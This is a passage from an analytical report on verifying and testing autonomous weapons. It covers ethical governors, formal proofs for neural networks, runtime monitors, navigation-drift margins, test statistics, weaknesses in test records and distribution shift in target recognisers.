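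The record of Auto GCAS is evidence that a monitor can keep a weapon inside a mapped area, provided that the weapon can determine its position, but not that a monitor can recognise who is in that area.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out the classic proposal for programming a weapon with the laws of war in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a 2007 technical report for the US Army, and in a book two years later. He named the central component the "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Arkin's governor works much like a runtime monitor, with legal rules in place of flight limits.

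The governor checks each lethal action that the rest of the robot's software proposes against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and obligations drawn from the mission's orders. The robot may fire only if at least one obligation applies and no prohibition does, so it holds fire by default. If an action passes, a second stage estimates the damage to civilians and civilian property and searches for a weapon and firing position that would reduce it. If no option keeps the expected harm in proportion to the target's military value, the robot does not fire.

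In one test, Arkin's group simulated a 2006 incident in Afghanistan in which American forces saw a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and held fire because the fighters were in a cemetery. The simulated aircraft also held fire. The case suits the governor because a programmer can mark a cemetery on a map.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, objected that the governor's rules depend on another component to classify objects first, and that no robot could reliably tell combatants from civilians. He also argued that programmers could not get a usable definition from the law, since Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as, roughly, anyone who is not a combatant. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), added that the distinction often depends on understanding people's intentions. In its example, a mother runs after her children because they are playing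 with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could understand what was happening, but a machine might detect only two armed figures and a third running towards it.

Arkin replied that critics were comparing robots with an ideal soldier. In a US Army survey in Iraq, fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. A robot has no fear or anger and doesn't have to shoot first to save itself, so it can wait for better information. Arkin proposed using such machines only for narrow tasks, such as countering snipers, and alongside human soldiers. He later supported a moratorium on their use until they could meet the standard.

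Human performance is a reasonable standard, and a weapon that caused fewer unlawful deaths than soldiers do in the same task would be hard to reject on safety grounds. But the reply does not answer Sharkey's point. A robot gains nothing by waiting calmly for better information if its sensors cannot supply it. Showing that a governor outperformed soldiers would also require measuring the error rates of both in the same situations, which Arkin's simulations did not do. The governor remains a useful design for rules that software can check, but it relies on the recogniser for the difficult judgements about people.

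### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range, whereas testing checks only the examples the program is run on. A boundary check might pass tests at a million positions and still have a fault that occurs only where the boundary crosses a particular line of longitude, a position that a proof would also cover.

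Engineers have been able to construct such proofs for decades for short programs made of written rules, such as a strike counter or an expiry check. But the proofs cover the program and its specification, which are both descriptions, and not the weapon itself. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which means checking whether engineers built the system right, from validation, which means checking whether they built the right system. They also point out that a proof about a moving vehicle relies on a model of how the vehicle moves, so the guarantee no longer holds if the real vehicle differs significantly from the model, as it might with a damaged wing.

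Neural networks are much harder to check. The founding example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its original table of advice exceeded two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University built a tool called Reluplex to check them. Each network has 300 units, and each unit either outputs zero or passes its input through. That gives 2^300 combinations, far too many to examine one by one. Reluplex avoids examining most of them by treating a unit's two behaviors as separate cases only when it has to.

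The researchers checked ten properties. One was that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise that the way is clear. The tool proved most of the properties, timed out on some, and found inputs for which the network violated others. Random testing would probably have missed these violations.

Newer tools can handle much larger networks, mostly by calculating the range of values that each layer can produce. The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which held its sixth round in 2025, has included image classifiers with millions of internal numbers. For those classifiers, the tools usually prove only that changes below a certain size to one particular image, such as a slight brightening of each pixel, will not alter its label. Proofs can also fail in practice because computers round numbers. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs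 that broke a "verified" property for this reason.

More computing power would not make these results sufficient for a weapon, because proving that a recogniser never mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher requires a mathematical definition of the set of all images that show civilian lorries. Nobody knows how to write that definition, which is why developers use a learned recogniser. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook recommends formal verification, among other methods, but still lists the unknown performance of opaque components in untested scenarios as an open problem.

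Some researchers therefore check each of the network's commands instead of trying to prove the network itself safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues extended the Simplex design so that even the backup controller can be a neural network. The monitor checks the backup's plan during operation. They proved that simulated groups of F-16s would not collide, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. As with Auto GCAS, the method worked because "do not collide" is a condition on positions and speeds.

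### A boundary and a drifting position

Software can enforce a geographical boundary better than any other limit, but it compares the boundary only with the weapon's estimate of its own position. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon loses satellite navigation and estimates its position from its own measurements of speed and direction, with an error of up to 2 per cent of the distance flown. After 20 kilometres, it may be 0.02 × 20,000 = 400 metres from its calculated position. If that calculated position is exactly on the edge of the permitted area, the weapon may be 400 metres outside it. The boundary in the software must therefore lie at least 400 metres inside the real one.

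That 400-metre margin reduces a square of five square kilometres to about 2.1 square kilometres, or 41 per cent of its original area, because each side shrinks from about 2,236 metres to 1,436 metres. Any school or hospital inside the square needs a 400-metre margin around it as well. If the weapon must not fly over the boundary, it also needs room to turn. At 50 metres per second, with a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, its turning radius is 50²/20 = 125 metres. This raises the margin to 525 metres and leaves only 28 per cent of the square.

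The error also keeps growing while the weapon searches, so a fixed margin of 400 metres would be adequate after 20 kilometres without a satellite fix but too small after 40. After about 56 kilometres, the error reaches 1,118 metres, half the width of the square, and the weapon could be outside the square even if its estimated position is at the centre. A sound design shrinks the permitted area as the flight goes on and forbids attacks once none is left.

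If "up to 2 per cent" describes the average drift in tests and not the maximum, some flights will drift further. A flight with 3 per cent drift would be 600 metres off after 20 kilometres, so even with a 400-metre margin it could strike 200 metres beyond the real boundary, with no warning in its log. An inspector can check for this by asking for the largest drift recorded in tests and the wind conditions at the time. A false satellite signal is more dangerous than a missing one, because the software may never switch to the wider margin. Comparing the satellite position with a second, independent estimate helps to reveal a false signal.

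### When the specification or the reading is wrong

The drift example illustrates a limitation of everything in this section. A rule depends on both its specification and the sensor reading that triggers it, and either can be wrong even when the other is right.

Engineers could prove that, for every possible target position, the software obeys a rule forbidding strikes within 500 metres of any hospital on a stored list. If medics opened a field hospital yesterday in a school gymnasium, the list does not include it, and the weapon may hit it without breaking any rule. The specification was meant to protect all hospitals but covers only those on the list. In the other kind of failure, the list is complete, but the weapon's estimate of its own position is wrong by 600 metres, so the software measures the distance from the wrong place.

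Faulty specifications are common, and the Pentagon's guidebook lists them first in its summary of difficulties. It describes requirements for autonomous systems as often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. "Minimise the risk to civilians", for example, is both subjective and untestable. A programmer has to turn it into numbers, and may settle a legal and moral question that nobody asked them to settle. An inspector should therefore compare the numbers in the code with the envelope that the commander approved, and find out who chose each number.

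Neither failure shows in the weapon's own log, because every check passed. People can find them only by comparing the log with an outside source, such as a drone's video of the strike or a current map from an aid organisation. Programmers can reduce errors from bad readings by requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree, although thick dust may make both fail. Detecting when the surroundings have become unfamiliar is a separate problem, which belongs in the discussion of changes between testing and combat.

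### When AI writes the code

Programmers increasingly use AI to write software, including military software, so AI may write the code that sets a weapon's limits. *Accelerated Mission Software* (DoW, 2026), an instruction that the Pentagon approved on 31 August and put into effect on 8 September, requires at a minimum that a person review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. (DoW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026).) The instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified, holds developers responsible for it, and requires them to record the AI models and versions they used.

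A weapon's boundary check and expiry clock would clearly count as critical, but the scheme has two weaknesses. A stored list of hospitals or a target profile may be loaded onto the weapon as data, and reviewers who look only at code changes could miss an error in it. The instruction also exempts software that the Pentagon funds as research or as a prototype, until it moves into acquisition or operational use. By then, a prototype may contain thousands of lines that nobody reviewed under the rule, and an inspector should ask whether anyone reviewed them later.

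At the Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, teams reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it goes into production, according to an official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. The figure suggests that human review can be demanding, but it doesn't measure how many faults remain in the accepted code. For code as short as a boundary check, reviewers can demand a formal proof in addition to reading the code, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

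## Testing before use and what the results prove

A formal proof covers only a program and its specification, so people still have to test how the finished weapon behaves. They do this in stages, from single components on a bench to ordinary crews using the weapon against an opposing team. Early tests are cheap and produce thousands of results, but under simplified conditions. Later tests are realistic but so expensive that a programme may run only a few dozen.

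Two US Department of Defense documents describe this work in detail. A guidebook from September 2025 covers developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. It is advisory and does not claim that following it will be enough. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, in which a separate organisation judges whether the system works for the people who will use it. The armed services must follow the manual unless the Pentagon's director of operational testing approves an exception. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, because procedures for testing them are still immature.

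### From the bench to the field

Testers of the weapon that searches for a mobile missile launcher start with one component, the recogniser, which they run alone on labelled images from the camera it will use. The guidebook recommends testing components first because a whole weapon can interact with the world in too many ways to test them all.

The manual divides the images into four sets. Developers train the network on one set, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers to measure the trained network. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It must contain no examples from the other three, resemble expected operations, and include kinds of example that were missing from training. If developers could see these images, they might adjust the network to score better on them, and the score would then overstate how well it handles new ones. The rule against shared examples still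 allows near-duplicates, such as two video frames of the same lorry taken a second apart. Testers get a more accurate result if they collect the fourth set on different days, in different places and from different vehicles.

**Simulation.** Next, testers connect the recogniser to the navigation and attack software and run everything in a computer-generated world, often much faster than real time. The guidebook mentions trillions of scenarios, which a supercomputer might manage with a simple model. The main purpose is to find which conditions matter. Where the software always succeeds or always fails, further tests add little, so the guidebook advises testers to save expensive live trials for conditions where the results vary.

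**Hardware.** Software that runs well on a workstation may be too slow on the weapon's computer. Testers therefore run it on the real processor and feed it simulated sensor data in real time. Suppose a decision to hold fire takes 0.2 seconds on the workstation and 1 second on the weapon. At 50 metres per second, the weapon would travel 50 metres before the decision instead of 10, and it may then be too late to turn away. Developers may also compress a network to fit a smaller chip. The compressed version can score some images differently, so the manual requires testers to consider the effects of compression.

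**Range trials.** The real weapon then flies on a closed range, where the test team plans and controls what it encounters. Testers can mix real and simulated objects, for instance by flying the weapon over an empty road while a computer adds a column of buses to its sensor data. This lets them study dangerous situations safely, but the trials cover only situations the team thought of.

**Operational trials.** Finally, ordinary users operate the weapon in a realistic exercise. A new operator with two weeks' training may not know which warnings matter, even though an engineer who helped to build the weapon does. The manual requires testers to evaluate the crew and the weapon together. They must assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it operates outside its expected limits, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. They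 must also assess the instructions given to users.

These trials also need an opposing side. The guidebook calls for testing against combined threats, since a weapon that copes with jamming and decoys separately may fail when it meets both. It also states that testers cannot fully simulate some threats. The manual adds attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting its training data or feeding it inputs designed to fool the recogniser. For cyberattack tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires representative users and an operationally representative environment, which can include maintenance crews, network administrators and the help desk.

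Testers repeat the stages as the design changes. According to the guidebook, if a range trial contradicts the simulation, testers should look for a flaw in the simulation, correct it and rerun the earlier tests. After the first operational test, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires additional tests for each new operating state, and may require a new operational test of the whole system if the permitted moves between states change. Letting a loitering weapon attack while still in transit, for example, would change the permitted moves.

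The guidebook also describes certification by task, much as a trainee pilot earns one qualification at a time. A service could approve a weapon for use against radars at sea, but not on land until it had tested the weapon there. This suits a weapon designed to operate in a narrow range of conditions, because testers can match each approval to the conditions they tested.

### Choosing the conditions

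Repeating one test many times shows how much the weapon's behavior varies under those conditions, but shows very little about how it would behave under others. The guidebook lists weather, terrain, background traffic, enemy actions and friendly forces among the factors that can affect the result, and estimates that they could easily produce billions or trillions of combinations.

Even a short list of factors produces too many combinations to test in full. Suppose testers choose ten factors for the launcher search: vehicle type, distance, viewing angle, light, dust, temperature, background, traffic, jamming and camouflage. If each has five levels, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. At ten trials a day, testing each combination once would take more than 2,600 years.

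Combinatorial testing, one of the methods that the manual names, reduces the number of runs needed. Testers can make sure that every pair of levels from different factors occurs together at least once, rather than cover every full combination. Ten factors with five levels each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, so there are 1,125 to cover. A single run covers 45 of them, one for each pair of factors, so testers need at least 25 runs. A design of exactly 25 runs works for at most six such factors. With ten, some combinations have to repeat, and testers need a few dozen runs.

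Some evidence suggests that testing pairs of factors is a good place to start. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied failures in several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser. Depending on the software, one or two factors were enough to trigger about 70 to 97 per cent of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. The study did not include neural networks, so these percentages may not apply to a learned recogniser.

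Pairwise tests can easily miss a failure that needs three factors together. Suppose that the recogniser mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher only at dusk, in dust and from behind. Ten factors with five levels each form 120 groups of three, and each group has 125 combinations of levels, which makes 15,000 in all. A design of 40 runs can cover at most 40 × 120 = 4,800 of them, so it leaves at least 68 per cent untested. Covering them all would take at least 125 runs, and even that design might miss this failure, because it also depends on a fourth factor, the type of vehicle.

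Even with more runs, the choice of conditions can leave some failures undetected. The weapon may fail at a dust level between two that the testers chose, or because of something they never listed, such as a new colour of paint. A single run will also usually miss a failure that occurs one time in ten under a given combination of conditions.

Software engineers also use "coverage" to mean the share of a program's lines that run during testing. According to the guidebook, 100 per cent coverage does not necessarily indicate whether the tests were adequate for the whole system. Every line of a recogniser may run when it examines just one photograph.

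Simpler weapons are easier to test. According to IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, traditional testing is effective for systems that apply simple thresholds or combine a few sensors, because their behaviour depends on few variables. A ship's gun that responds to speed, direction and distance fits that description better than a drone that interprets images of a town.

Testing a weapon in many conditions also cannot show how often it will fail in use. Heavy dust might appear in one test run in five but on only one day in a hundred in the field, so the share of failed runs is not the mission's failure rate. The same is true when testers concentrate on difficult conditions, as the guidebook advises. Testers need one set of trials to search for failures and another, which resembles real use, to estimate how common failures are.

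### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that the weapon fails in a share p of trials and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean record, statisticians set this chance equal to 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. This is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were that high or higher, n tests would produce no failures at most 5 per cent of the time.

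| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Thirty successful live trials are compatible with a weapon that fails almost one time in ten. Failures during testing quickly increase the number of trials needed. To keep the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 per cent, testers need about 473 trials if one fails and about 628 if two fail.

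A bound of 1 per cent may still be too high. In the earlier example of a search over 50 square kilometres, a false-match rate of 1 per cent meant that the weapon would attack one civilian truck on average. To support the rate of 1 in 10,000 that made a wide search easier to justify, testers would have to test the weapon on almost 30,000 civilian trucks in a row without a false match. They could run that many tests with recorded images, but not with live flights.

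The calculation assumes that the trials are random draws from real use and that each one adds new information. Testers can violate the second assumption without noticing. Suppose that 30 flights each pass ten identical lorries in the same light, and the recogniser treats all ten alike. If it makes no errors, the flights provide only 30 separate trials and a bound of 9.5 per cent. The report may list 300 clean results, which would wrongly suggest a bound of 1 per cent.

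Breaking the first condition can be worse. Suppose that the false-match rate is 0.1 per cent in clear air and 5 per cent in dust, and that half of the vehicles the weapon meets in use will be in dust. Its false-match rate in use is then 2.55 per cent. If the testers show it 299 vehicles in clear air, there is a 74 per cent chance that it makes no mistakes and they report a bound of 1 per cent. That bound would be correct only for clear air. Testing more vehicles in clear air would lower the reported bound but not the rate in use. Combat also differs from the test range in ways that no sampling plan can fully anticipate, partly because the enemy chooses some of the conditions.

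### Failures too rare to measure

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, showed how quickly this approach becomes impossible. The paper covered software such as an airliner's flight controls, where engineers aim for about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of 3/n, testers would need three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure to support a claim that the software meets this target. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 34 years.

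Butler and Finelli then considered the usual ways around the problem. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as engineers fix faults, then extend the curve to predict later rates. The guidebook recommends such growth curves for tracking progress, but warns that a badly chosen model gives unreliable predictions and that most models ignore changes in the environment. Testers can check a prediction of an ordinary failure rate by continuing the test, but checking an extremely low one would again take thousands of years.

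Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that they will not all fail at once. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together much more often than independence would predict. Measuring how often versions fail together takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails equally rarely. Weapons with the same recogniser all share one version of it, and IDA warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps simultaneously across a whole force.

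The argument is less damaging for weapons than for airliners, because few people would demand a rate of one in a billion for a weapon. Soldiers with rifles do not come close to it. But the argument still rules out claims such as "the weapon will never strike outside its boundary" if their only support is a series of successful flights. For a boundary, engineers can add a formal proof and a runtime monitor to the flight tests. Under the guidebook, engineers could offer weaker evidence about the complex software when a validated monitor is on board. That is reasonable for limits on position, time and number of strikes, but not for false matches, which a monitor cannot detect.

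### When a simulation counts as evidence

A computer can run a million simulated trials overnight, but those trials measure the weapon's failure rate in the simulated world, so testers have to show how closely that world matches the real one. Pentagon policy requires them to validate each simulation and have it accredited for a specific use. A model good enough for studying fuel consumption may be useless for studying how dust affects a camera.

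Testers validate a simulation by running the same trial in the simulation and in the real world, then comparing the results. They should compare the spread as well as the average, as the guidebook advises. In an invented example, a weapon has to recognise a launcher at least 800 metres away to have time to attack. In simulation, it does so at 1,000 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 100 metres. In live flights, the average is similar, at 980 metres, but the standard deviation is 250 metres. If both sets of distances follow a bell curve, the weapon recognises the launcher too late in about 2 per cent of simulated flights and about 24 per cent of real ones, a roughly tenfold difference that comparing only the averages would miss.

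The guidebook also recommends running the weapon's actual software in the simulation, not a simplified copy, and using government-owned simulations so that the developer does not control the test. Some decision software works properly only in real time, so running the simulation faster may change its behaviour. The manual requires testers to record which versions of the simulation's hardware and software they used, because a comparison from last year may not apply to this year's model.

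A few live trials can validate a simulation's predictions about quantities that vary on every flight, such as recognition distance or position error, but not its predictions about rare failures. If a simulation predicts a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, 30 live trials without a failure are consistent with that rate, but they would also be consistent with a predicted rate of 5 per cent.

Bayesian statistics, which the guidebook recommends, let testers combine evidence from simulations and live trials by starting with a prior estimate and updating it after each live trial. If testers give their simulation the same weight as 200 live trials without a failure, they need only 99 actual live trials without a failure to reach an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate, because that bound requires 299 in total. Without the simulation, the same 99 trials give a bound of 3 per cent. The method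 is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 200, which testers have to justify by comparing simulated and real trials.

Failures in simulation are easier to use than successes. If the simulated weapon wrongly attacks a fuel tanker at dusk, testers can recreate the scene on the range and see whether the real weapon does the same. If it does, they have found a fault that might have taken years of ordinary flights to appear. Finding faults this way is probably the most valuable use of simulation alongside a small number of live trials, and it works even when the simulation is too crude to estimate a failure rate.

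DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says testers must combine digital models with live data so that they can validate and update the models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, recommends that test plans specify when testers will rely on simulation and how they will validate it. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder to declare a simulation valid just because the live trials were late or too expensive.

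### Trials that went wrong

Software that performs well in simulation may perform differently in a real aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had an AI pilot that easily beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights. When engineers put it in a real aircraft, with a test pilot on board who could take over, it suddenly stopped performing as it had in the simulation, according to CNAS researcher Josh Wallin in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

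The programme recovered, and AI-controlled jets later flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA said in 2024 that its team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the flights did not all test the same system. The team could use them to find and fix faults, but the zero-failure calculation would apply only to flights with the final version. The winning software in DARPA's simulated contest was also trained by reinforcement learning, so a weapon built in the same way would fall outside the current manual.

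Other failures appear only when separately built parts have to work together. In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents during US Navy tests of autonomous boats. In one, off the California coast, a Saronic boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software fault, a BlackSea Technologies boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed in the water. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but rescuers pulled the captain out. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

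Neither accident involved an attack on a target, so they provide no evidence of how well an autonomous weapon would recognise one. But they show why testers cannot approve a system by testing only its parts. An engine controller might execute every command correctly, and the autonomy software might send the right commands for the state it has recorded for the boat, yet the boat could still accelerate at the wrong moment if the two have recorded different states. The guidebook adds that even integration tests cannot reveal every unexpected behaviour, so it recommends trials at several levels of complexity.

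Accidents in testing are also partly a sign that testing works. The Navy learned of these faults in trials, and a programme that never had an accident might have tested too cautiously to find its faults. Whether the Navy benefited depends on whether engineers then found the causes and testers repeated the same manoeuvres with the corrected software.

### The state of American testing

*Safe and Effective* (Wallin, CNAS, 2025) examines how the Pentagon tests AI and autonomous systems. It credits the department with a long and successful record of fielding advanced technology, but its recommendations point to gaps in basic information and equipment. It recommends that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because users and testers may otherwise not know. A tester who does not know that a target-tracking unit contains a neural network has no reason to ask for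 its training data. The paper also recommends that the Pentagon supply shared, validated simulation tools so that programmes do not each build their own.

CNAS also recommends that developers, testers and operators work together to keep revising the technical measures used in testing, which may not correspond directly to performance in operations. A recogniser that identifies 99 per cent of images correctly can still be a poor choice for a mission if most of its errors involve ambulances. CNAS wants the Pentagon to turn principles such as "equitability" into quantities that testers can assess. That may be useful for a personnel system, but for a weapon it is probably more urgent to define an unintended engagement precisely enough that two testers would count the same events.

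CNAS also proposes that the Pentagon revise its safety rules for tests, arguing that failures of uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human life. Looser rules could allow more trials, and the calculations above show how much testers need them. But uncrewed vehicles usually have people nearby, as in the case of the support boat that capsized. It would be safer to relax rules that protect only the prototype and keep those that protect the crews around it.

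These problems are not new. A National Academies (2023) study of testing quoted a national commission's 2021 warning that AI would need an entirely new type of test and evaluation. The manual and the guidebook have since supplied procedures, but some of the necessary tools do not exist yet. For example, the guidebook recommends comparing autonomous systems with the standards human operators must meet, but says the tools for this are still in development. Without them, it is difficult to test the claim that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The Pentagon also cut the staff of its operational test office in 2025, which makes its procedures harder to apply.

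### Signs of a weak test record

Removing failures from the count is the most damaging fault in a test record. Some exclusions are legitimate, for example when the range's radar breaks down and nobody can tell what the weapon did. But a team may also exclude an embarrassing result by labelling it "unrepresentative". Suppose a weapon fails 5 times in 300 trials and the team excludes all five failures. The remaining 295 trials give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 per cent, while the full record gives about 3.5 per cent. A sound test plan lists the grounds for exclusion in advance, and these apply to successes as well as failures. A reviewer can check for missing trials by comparing the number in the final report with the range's flight log.

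Teams can also hide failures by restarting a test series. A weapon that fails in 1 per cent of trials has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If the team starts a new series after each failure, without fixing anything, it has about a 40 per cent chance of getting a clean series within ten attempts. Even if every statement in the report on the clean series were true, its conclusion would be unreliable unless the report also mentioned the failed ones.

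Scripted opponents weaken a trial in a more subtle way. In a scripted trial, the opposing team switches on its jammer at ten o'clock and places its decoys in assigned spots. The weapon's developers may know the plan, and even if they don't, the opponents can't exploit weaknesses they notice during the exercise. Scripts are useful on the range, where testers need to repeat the same event, but they are unsuitable for an operational trial. The results are more convincing if the opposing team had time to study the weapon, could choose its own methods, and sometimes won.

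Developers at the controls can make a weapon look more reliable and easier to use than it is. A company engineer who sees the navigation display flicker may restart the system before the trial begins, without thinking of it as a failure. An ordinary crew might not know that the flicker matters. Engineers have to be present in early tests, but the record should show every time they adjusted or restarted something. If they continue to intervene during the operational trial, it measures how the weapon performs with its developers' help, which will not be available in combat.

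Changing the software weakens the test record, even when the change looks minor. If engineers fix a fault after trial 200, the first 200 trials tested a different system. Testers may be able to show that the change could not affect some functions, such as the strike counter, and keep the earlier results for those. This is much harder with a retrained recogniser, because training can produce a different network even from the same data. The manual requires test plans to track versions of the data and the model, and to clarify whether any training happens during the tests. A reviewer can therefore ask for the version number used in each trial and compare it with the version the service intends to use.

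A test record with no failures also deserves suspicion. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, advises that people who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough. The manual requires testers to document unexpected outcomes and behaviour, so a thorough programme should have a list of them. If the list is empty, the reviewer should check which conditions the team tried and whether any test pushed the weapon far enough to find where it begins to fail.

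## Why behaviour changes between testing and combat

A weapon may behave differently in combat than in testing, even if its software has not changed, because combat brings conditions that the testers did not choose. This change in conditions, called distribution shift, can affect any weapon. Systems that learned to recognise objects from data are especially vulnerable because nobody chose the features they rely on.

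### What a recogniser picks up in training

Training teaches an image-recognition network to rely on any features that separate the labelled images, whether or not they are relevant. Suppose developers photograph missile launchers on grass at an army base and civilian lorries on public roads. The grass separates the two groups almost as well as the launch tube does, and the network may rely on both. It will pass any test that uses more images from the same places, but in combat it may mistake a civilian lorry parked on grass for a missile launcher.

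Sara Beery and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology found this pattern with wildlife camera images in 2018. Networks that recognised animals well at the locations in their training images did much worse on the same species at new locations.

War changes nearly everything in a sensor's image of a vehicle, including the ground under it, its outline and the heat of its engine. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, still lists unfamiliar imaging conditions and sensors, partly hidden targets and electronic jamming among the difficulties a good system must handle.

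Testing a weapon in only one environment can make it perform worse elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust the network to score better there, they may unknowingly make it worse in the tropics, even though its training data included the tropics. The paper presents this as an argument, without measurements. Inspectors could still check where the tests that guided adjustments took place, because diverse training data is little assurance if those tests were all in one place.

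### The Air Force trial of 2021

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described the best-known military example. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On this data, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

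Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that a program becomes brittle when its developers have too many images from one viewpoint and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but air forces cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle.

The trial is useful as history, but it is weak evidence. Simpson gave round figures in a talk and did not say how many images were used or what counted as a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from this account which change lowered the program's score. Later accounts have also embellished the trial. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test.

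### Newer measurements

Recent research has measured the effect, though mostly with public images rather than weapons. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) examined networks that detect tiny warm objects in infrared images. The researchers tested one network, RPCANet, on four datasets, including one of small ships seen from space that differed drastically from the others. They divided the number of target pixels that the network marked correctly by the number of pixels that it marked, belonged to the target, or both, so a perfect score is 1. The network scored 0.608, 0.543, 0.291 and 0.001, and the researchers attributed the sharp drop to distribution shift.

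This measure penalises slight position errors heavily when targets are small. If a target is two pixels by two and the network marks a square of the same size one pixel to the side, the score is only 2/6, or 0.33, although a missile would probably still hit. A score of 0.001 is too low to be explained this way, because it means the network marked almost nothing correctly. But the change from ordinary infrared scenes to satellite pictures of ships is very large, so the result shows how far performance can fall but is weaker evidence of how much a week of fog would reduce it.

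Researchers have built other datasets to study smaller changes one at a time. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) varies the weather in simulated aerial images. It provides six sets of images under different weather conditions, six detection models to compare, and further test sets that mix weather conditions. *AVID* (2026) pairs colour and infrared images of tiny airborne targets and degrades them in seven ways at five levels of severity, which gives 35 degraded versions of a scene. Testers can use the severity levels to find when a recogniser starts to fail, which is more useful than an average score.

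*AVID* also shows that the same disturbance can alter different parts of a colour image and an infrared one, which supports the advice to make two kinds of sensor agree before an attack. However, its 115 source videos all come from surveillance settings, and its artificial fog reflects programmers' assumptions about real fog. Failing on these datasets therefore reveals a problem with a recogniser, but passing is fairly weak evidence that it will work in combat.

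Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, is one of the few military software systems for which accuracy figures are available. People still make the decision to strike. According to Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, but under 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are second-hand and two years old, so current versions may do better. The size of the drop matters more than the starting point, because a commander who relied on the 60 per cent figure in bad weather would expect about twice as many correct identifications as the system delivered.

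### An enemy who changes the conditions

An autonomous system's behaviour is harder to predict in combat than in most civilian settings because the enemy adapts to the weapon by hiding or disguising equipment, putting out decoys and moving in vehicles that the weapon does not recognise. The enemy keeps using whatever works, so over time the weapon meets the conditions it handles worst.

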